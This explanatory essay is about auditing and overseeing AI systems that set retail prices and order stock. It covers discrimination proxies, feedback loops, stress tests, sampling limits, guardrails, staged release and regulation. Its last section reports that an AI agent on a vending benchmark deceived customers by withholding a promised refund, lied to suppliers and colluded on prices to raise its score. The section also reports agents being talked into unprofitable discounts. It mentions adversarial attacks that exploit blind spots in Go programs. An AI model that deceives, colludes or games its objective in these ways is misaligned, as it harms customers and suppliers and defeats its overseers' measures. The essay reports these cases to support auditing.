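California's law covers algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It probably doesn't cover a retailer that builds its own network, even if the network learns to collude. It is less clear whether the law covers two shops that ask the same commercial language model to set prices using each other's published prices.

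Companies should not count on these gaps. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Cues that stand in for a protected trait

A company may leave race out of its data and still treat people differently by race, because other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information. Postal code is a familiar example, but a network may use proxies that nobody would recognize.

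In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Experts looking at the same images could not do this. The researchers tested obvious explanations such as body mass index, which scored only 0.55 by itself. The networks still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays.

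Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later traced at least part of the signal to how hospitals took and processed the images, rather than to patients' bodies.

These networks were trained to find race, so the study leaves open whether a network trained to detect disease uses it. But the study does show that if one did, an expert could look at every image and every diagnosis without noticing. Reading the list of inputs wouldn't reveal it either, so the auditor has to compare what happens to each group.

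In *Amazon Doesn't Consider the Race of Its Customers. Should It?*, Ingold and Soper (2016) compared Amazon's map of free same-day delivery with census data. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a covered area. In Boston, the service left out the largely Black neighborhood of Roxbury but covered the areas around it. Amazon said it did not use race and had chosen areas by factors such as the number of Prime members and the distance to a warehouse. It later extended the service to Roxbury.

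An auditor can check how much of such a gap a legitimate factor explains. Here is an invented city with 100,000 residents in each of two groups:

| Distance from warehouse | Group A residents | Share covered | Group B residents | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 60,000 | 90% | 40,000 | 60% |
| Far | 40,000 | 40% | 60,000 | 30% |
| All | 100,000 | 70% | 100,000 | 42% |

The gap is 28 percentage points. If group B had the same coverage as group A at each distance, its total would be 40% × 90% + 60% × 40% = 60%. Distance therefore accounts for 10 points of the gap, and the other 18 need another explanation.

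The auditor must be careful about which explanations for the gap to accept. Suppose the company shows that group B's areas placed fewer orders last year. If they ordered less because delivery was slow, adjusting for past orders would hide the harm. The company and the auditor should agree on which factors are legitimate before anyone calculates the gap.

To check prices, the auditor can compare the average price or discount each group received for the same product in the same week. The auditor can also create test accounts that differ only in address and compare what each is offered. The calibration check already produces forecast errors by group, and these may show that the system regularly understocks shops in some neighborhoods.

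Many retailers do not record customers' race. They can use the racial makeup of each neighborhood, or estimate race from surnames and addresses, but both methods misclassify people and can make a price gap look larger or smaller than it is. Someone outside the pricing team should hold these estimates to keep them from being used to set prices. Whether a gap is unlawful or unfair depends on the reason for it and on whether the company could meet its needs in another way.

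### Decisions that spoil the next round of data

A system that learns from recent sales learns partly from its own decisions. Suppose a shop's customers want 80 umbrellas in a dry week and 120 in a wet one, and half of all weeks are wet, so average demand is 100. The shop stocks whatever the system forecasts, and the system's next forecast is the average of what the shop sold.

| Round | Forecast and stock | Average sales | Average left over | Average missed sales |
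|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 85 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

In the first round, the shop sells 80 in dry weeks and all 100 in wet ones, so the next forecast is 90. The shop then stocks less, so it sells less in wet weeks, and the forecast falls again. If this continues, the forecast approaches 80 and the shop stocks only enough for dry weeks.

The company's measures improve as this happens. Leftover stock falls by three quarters. The forecast's average error against recorded sales falls from 10 to 2.5, because the forecast differs from sales only in dry weeks. The stockout rate stays at 50%, so an alarm triggered by changes in it would not go off. Only missed sales get worse, and the shop doesn't record them.

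Estimating the demand hidden by stockouts breaks the loop if the estimates are right. If products that the company deliberately overstocked sell far more than forecast, the loop is probably still operating. An auditor can also simulate the whole cycle with constant demand, retraining the system after each round. The forecast should stay constant too, so any steady drift comes from the system.

Prices can bias later data by changing which customers come back. A system that retrains after losing customers will learn only from those who stayed. *Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a fashion platform where margins rose 8% in 21 days after an AI took over pricing, and sales were down 40% three months later. The paper does not name the platform or show that the prices caused the fall, so the example is weak evidence, but it illustrates why a pricing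 trial should follow customers for months.

### Zillow Offers

The American property company Zillow started Zillow Offers in 2018. The business bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them, using algorithms to estimate what each home would sell for.

Zillow described some of what went wrong in its own statements. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the quarter before. In October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of work on homes it had already agreed to buy. On November 2 it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said home prices had been much harder to forecast than the company expected.

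Most explanations of why the forecasts led to such losses are later interpretations. Shareholders who sued Zillow allege that managers had added to the algorithm's prices to win more homes. If so, people caused part of the loss. Other commentators blame a change in the housing market that the algorithm's forecasts were slow to reflect.

Another common explanation is that owners knew things about their homes that the algorithm did not account for. Suppose the algorithm values three similar-looking homes at $300,000 each, and their true values are $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000. The estimates are right on average. But if Zillow offers $300,000 for each, the owner of the best home refuses and the other two accept, so Zillow pays $600,000 for homes worth $580,000. The algorithm's average accuracy across all homes does not reveal this loss, because Zillow buys only the homes whose owners accept.

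The Zillow case is evidence that a company should score its estimates separately on the homes it bought. The same applies to a shop that buys used goods or accepts trade-ins. The case is weaker evidence of a feedback loop, though people sometimes describe it as one, in which Zillow's own high purchase prices raised its later estimates. That could happen, since recent sales are evidence of what nearby homes are worth, but Zillow gave an explanation about forecasting and did not mention such a loop.

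### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Programs have played the board game Go better than any human since AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. One of the strongest is KataGo, which learned mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, but human amateurs could beat the second program.

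Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, and then surround the ring. KataGo apparently didn't detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. A human beginner who noticed the threat would have defended. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. The trick worked on other leading Go programs too.

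KataGo's record against normal opponents did not reveal this weakness, because normal opponents rarely build such positions. The pricing programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied had a similar fault. They behaved sensibly near the prices they usually charged but almost randomly at other prices, because they had rarely encountered them.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs: training KataGo on positions from the attack, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and building a program with a different type of neural network. The repairs gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three resulting programs, mostly with variations on the ring trick. Repairs are probably harder for a shop, which lacks Go's fixed rules and unlimited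 practice games.

Failures of this kind are less likely in retail because retailers do not usually face an opponent who searches for their system's weaknesses. But a rival can experiment with its own prices to see how a pricing program responds, and resellers look for products that a program has priced too low.

### Stress tests and what they can miss

A stress test puts a frozen copy of the system into unusual situations. An auditor can start with past emergencies and events that worry experienced staff, such as a port closing or a product appearing in a popular video. People think of only some of the possible problems, so the auditor should also use a computer to search for others, as the Go attackers did. The computer repeatedly changes the inputs within realistic limits and keeps the changes that make the decision worse.

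The search needs a definition of "worse", which is difficult when nobody knows the right decision. The auditor can often state how two decisions should be related instead:

- If 50 more umbrellas are already on their way, the new order should not go up.
- If every price and cost is converted to another currency, the system should choose the same price after conversion.
- If a supplier becomes slower, the target for total stock should not normally fall.

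Language models may well fail the currency test, which is why, Garra explains, Fish and colleagues varied the scale of prices in their experiment. A failure isn't always a mistake, since the network may have learned a valid exception, but it shows the auditor where to look.

Passing many tests gives limited assurance. If a system handles *n* randomly chosen situations without a serious error, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate in similar situations is below about 3 / *n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000. For a company like Alibaba, with more than a million SKU-warehouse combinations, an error rate at that limit could still mean about 1,000 serious errors each time the system ordered for all of them. The limit also applies only to situations like those the tests sampled.

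A computer search for failures is better targeted than random testing, but if it finds none, a better search still might. A search may also find failures in situations that could never happen, such as a heat wave that doubles demand for umbrellas and snow shovels on the same day. Someone who knows the business has to rule these situations out, and may wrongly dismiss a strange case that later occurs.

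When a test finds a real fault, the company should repair it and then run a new search against the repaired version, because repeating the old test would show only that the system now passes that test.

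## How much authority to grant and how to supervise it

A system that passes every stress test may still have faults that nobody has found, so a company also has to limit how much damage the system can do before someone notices. Companies already do this with people. For example, a new buyer may place orders only up to a certain amount, which rises as the buyer builds a track record.

In an ordinary company, managers write rules, and front-line staff follow them and use discretion where the rules don't cover a case. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* how this arrangement changes when a learned system replaces the staff. Developers turn the managers' goals into an exact objective, and the system derives its own rules from data. Nobody at the front line can then notice that a rule makes no sense for a particular customer, and auditors who used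 to ask staff for their reasons may find no record of any. Caetano and colleagues also warn that organizations have an incentive to underestimate a risk wherever the assessment leaves room for discretion. The team that built a system is therefore the wrong one to set its limits.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a planner reviews 100 randomly chosen orders and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^100, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. The planner can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%, but not that it is below 1%.

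This is the same 3 / *n* limit for *n* clean cases that applied to stress tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. One error in the sample raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two errors raise it to 6.3.

| Orders reviewed | Limit if none is wrong | Limit if one is wrong | Working days, at two minutes an order |
|---|---|---|---|
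| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 12.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 125 |

To show that fewer than 1 order in 10,000 is seriously wrong, a planner would have to review about 30,000 orders and find no serious errors, which would take half a year. Someone also has to define "seriously wrong" in a way that a reviewer can apply. Nobody can look at an order for 120 umbrellas and see that it should have been 90, but a planner can check later whether an order gave the shop more than ten weeks of stock.

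When errors are correlated, the company needs many more cases to establish the same limit. Suppose the 30,000 orders come from 30 weeks, with 1,000 orders in each, and errors in the same week have a correlation of only 0.01. The factor used earlier for forecast misses, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is then about 11. The 30,000 orders count as roughly 2,700 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If errors arrive all at once, as when a data feed fails, the company has in effect only 30 observations, one per week, and can't rule out a failure in one week out of ten, however many orders it reviews from those weeks.

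The limit also assumes that reviewers recognize every error. If they catch only a share *d* of errors, the limit becomes 3 / (*n* × *d*). For example, if a reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted orders that are 30% too large, *d* is 0.15 for that kind of error. If the same reviewer then checks 100 orders and finds none with that error, we can conclude only that fewer than about 20% of orders have it.

Random samples are also bad at finding rare disasters. If 10 orders out of 10,000 would be disastrous and a planner reviews 100 at random, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of the 10. It is better to review every order above a certain size and sample the rest.

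### Turning the error rate into a limit

A company can combine the error rate with the size of its decisions. Suppose the network has passed 100 reviews, places *N* orders a week, and can lose at most *L* on any one of them. At the limit of what the reviews allow, the average weekly loss is at most

(3 / *n*) × *N* × *L*

With a cap of 200 umbrellas per order at a cost of 8 each, *L* is 1,600. If the network places 1,000 orders a week, the weekly loss could average 48,000. If the company is willing to risk only 12,000 a week, it can give the network 250 orders a week, lower the cap to 50 umbrellas, or wait until 400 orders have passed review.

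This calculation works only if errors are scattered. A single fault that raised every order to the cap would cost 1.6 million in one week. The company therefore needs a second cap, on total spending. If it normally spends 400,000 a week, it could stop automatic ordering once the week's total reaches 500,000 and have a person decide which of the remaining orders to send.

These guardrails belong in ordinary software between the network and the supplier, where the network can't change them. They are simple to write but easy to get wrong.

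A spending cap doesn't prevent orders that are too small. If the network orders no umbrellas before a wet month, it stays within every limit, but the shop loses sales. The company therefore also needs a minimum order or a low-stock alarm for important products.

A limit on each step doesn't limit the total change. A price that may rise by 10% a week can rise by 159% in ten weeks. Weekly price limits like Zalando's therefore work best alongside a fixed minimum and maximum price.

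A tight guardrail can also replace the network's decisions. If a cap changes 15% of all orders, the company is using the cap instead of the network for those products. Ningyuan Chen and colleagues' warning about human caps that are too low also applies here. The company should record how often each guardrail takes effect, and it can ask a person to decide on orders just above the cap instead of cutting them automatically.

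### Decisions that can be undone

The same error rate matters less when the company can reverse the decision. It can usually cancel a purchase order until the supplier ships the goods. It can raise a price again after an unwise markdown, but it can't get back the umbrellas it sold at a loss in the meantime.

A company can make some decisions easier to reverse by waiting before it carries them out. DeepStock places an order for each product every few days, so holding orders for three hours would do almost no harm and would give software and planners time to stop a bad batch. DoorDash's dispatch software has only seconds to decide, so its limits have to work automatically.

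The most important way to reverse course is to go back to the incumbent policy, which a holdout group keeps in working order. Someone on duty needs permission to switch back without calling a meeting, and the company should rehearse doing so. Switching back does not cancel orders already on their way, though a policy that accounts for total stock will order less until the excess has sold.

The incumbent policy is no help if it depends on whatever has failed. If the stock records are wrong, for example, both policies will use bad data. The company then needs a cruder fallback, such as repeating last month's average order or freezing prices.

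### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

Suppose a shop needed 120 umbrellas and received 500. To find out why, an auditor needs the inputs exactly as the network received them, the version of the network, its output before any guardrail changed it, any override, and the final order sent to the supplier. With these records, the auditor can run that version on the same inputs and see where the number came from.

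| What the records show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast input was 400 instead of 40 | Data error | Repair the feed and check every other order that used it |
| The inputs were normal, and the previous version would have ordered 120 | Retraining | Return to the previous version |
| The network chose 120, but the order went out as 500 | An override or a fault in later software | Check who or what changed it |
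| The inputs were normal, and both versions chose 500 | A pattern that the network learned, whether true or false | Compare similar past orders with their results |

Only in the last row does the auditor face tacit pattern knowledge. Good records keep the other three causes from passing as a mystery.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. DeepStock's 190 features take up less than a kilobyte per order, so saving them for weekly orders across a million SKU-warehouse combinations would take about 40 gigabytes a year. Companies commonly make the mistake of overwriting old stock figures with current ones, or of keeping the network but not the software that prepared its inputs. A company can check for these mistakes by rerunning a few randomly chosen old decisions each month and confirming that the numbers match.

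Reruns are less reliable for a language model because it may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may withdraw it. The company should therefore save all the model's inputs and outputs, including search results and the commands it sent to other software.

### Releasing authority in stages

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a staged release that began on October 5, 2026. An AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

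By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error would put the error rate below about 3%, and 500 would put it below 0.6%. These assurances are modest, but they are easier to accept because the short list of treatments limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

The weekly sample can detect only a large deterioration. A sample of 20 prescriptions, for example, would include at least one error in 88% of weeks if the error rate jumped to 10%, but in only 18% of weeks if it rose to 1%. A company that copies this scheme should set a required result for each stage as well as a number of cases, so that a system with a poor record can't gain authority just by handling more cases.

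Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a promotion rule for language-model agents that learn from a professional. The agent has a separate level of authority for each skill. It begins by observing, then writes drafts for a supervisor to review, then prepares work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Each promotion after the first has three basic conditions: people must be correcting the agent less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate must be below a set threshold, and a person must authorize the change. Demotion is automatic if corrections become too frequent or the cases too unfamiliar.

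It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because demoting a bad ordering system a month late can fill a warehouse with excess stock, while promoting a good one a month late only wastes some of the planners' time.

But the correction rate is a poor measure of skill. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that made no mistakes, because its correction rate could not fall. The rate also falls when a reviewer gradually stops paying attention, and the rule rewards that decline too. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this danger and recommend occasionally testing reviewers with planted errors.

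A company can also use the planted errors to adjust the figures. Suppose reviewers used to correct 12 orders in every 100 and now correct 3. If they caught 80% of planted errors before and catch 20% now, the estimated true number of errors per 100 orders was 12 / 0.8 = 15 and is still 3 / 0.2 = 15, so the system has not improved. This assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

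Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, the company behind the proposal. Their small pilot used a language model to score answers and did not test the promotion rule, so the rule is best treated as a design to try out.

Retraining complicates any staged release because the track record comes from a version that no longer places the orders. If a system like DeepStock went back to the first stage with each retraining, every month and a half, it would never get past the early stages. One compromise is to let a new version keep its predecessor's authority for products where the two place nearly the same orders, and to start it one stage lower where they differ.

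### What American bank regulators recommend

Banks have supervised opaque models for longer than retailers have, and American regulators have written the most developed guidance on how to do it. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a retailer can borrow four of its ideas.

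A model's materiality determines how much supervision it needs. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business its output affects. A network that orders all of a retailer's products is material, while one that orders only gift wrap probably isn't. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

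Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to question the model, are independent enough to do so honestly, and have enough standing to get it changed. An analyst who can write a critical memo but can't delay a launch fails the last condition, which is easy to neglect. When a network has tacit pattern knowledge, challengers can question the choice of test weeks, the estimates of missing demand and the size of the caps without knowing the right number of umbrellas.

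Conceptual soundness concerns how developers built the model, including its assumptions, data and early tests. The regulators accept that examining the theory behind a model works better for some models than others. For the rest, they suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. A network with no theory behind it can therefore still pass this part of a review.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what then happened. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, the regulators recommend using numerical outcomes analysis to assess the quality of that judgment. They mean human judgment, such as a lender's opinion of how much weight to give a borrower's history. But the same reasoning applies to patterns a network has learned, because in both cases the results are easier to examine than the reasons.

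The guidance also ties a model's authority to the evidence supporting it. Banks usually validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the Federal Reserve advises telling the people affected about the model's limitations and considering controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

SR 26-2 is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the 2011 version told banks to review each model at least once a year and to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The new version explicitly requires neither. A retailer that uses SR 26-2 as a template should restore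 both, but should review a network that changes every six weeks more than once a year.

### Generative and agentic AI in banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because the regulators consider both new and quickly changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin that announced the guidance, said the regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as "planned" on July 9. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list running to November 13, does not include it.

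On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its bank examiners a framework for "super intelligence", a term it takes from a recent executive order and uses for AI in general. The framework suggests basing controls on the possible consequences of a failure and on how much authority the bank has given the system, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a one-line pricing formula that can change every shelf label deserves closer supervision than a large network whose suggestions a buyer enters by hand.

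According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it suggests that a bank write down, before launch, what a system may do, what it is not for, which data it may use and when a person must review or suspend it. It also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Which one a bank uses may depend on how many decisions the system makes and whether the bank can reverse them. The framework advises monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which is sensible because a small sample of ordinary cases will usually contain none of those events.

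### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months.

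A supervisor can meet the duty to understand a system's limits without understanding each decision. A planner who knows that a network does badly on new products knows one of its limits, even if nobody can say why it ordered 120 umbrellas.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

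Ordinary stock ordering and retail pricing are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, life and health insurance pricing, and software that assigns work to people according to their behavior or personal traits. A program that only puts a van's stops in order probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that used drivers' past behavior to assign routes might. Most retailers will therefore have no duty under Article 14, although pricing laws still apply to them. They can still use the article as a checklist, since a reviewer must be able to reverse a decision or stop the system in order to oversee it.

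### Agents that run a whole shop

A language-model agent can choose products, email suppliers, set prices and answer customers, so limits on one kind of decision no longer cover everything it can do. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to people who talked it into them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

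In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent acting as manager. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. The manager, also a Claude model, helped less, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. The agents were also willing to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

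Andon Labs also built a simulated vending business, in which each agent starts with $500. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

In a later version of Vending-Bench that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, a record at the time. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the agent promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't pay it, lied to suppliers, and coordinated prices with competing agents. Withholding a refund leaves more money in the bank, so the score rewarded the dishonesty. Newer models may earn more, but their balances won't show whether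 they earned the money honestly.

A company that lets an agent run a shop should therefore check what the agent does as well as what it earns. Software can compare the refunds the agent promised with the payments it made. The payment system should enforce spending caps, because customers can talk an agent out of caps that exist only in its instructions. A person should sign any contract that commits the shop for months. A second agent can help with routine checks, but it is likely to share the first one's weaknesses if both are the same model.

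These agents are especially hard to audit by sampling, because each decision depends on earlier ones and a whole run may count as a single case. Five simulated years without a disaster are consistent with a disaster in as many as 45% of years. Bringing that upper limit below 1% takes about 300 simulated years without a disaster. A company can simulate that many, but the result is useful only if the simulated customers try the same tricks as real ones.
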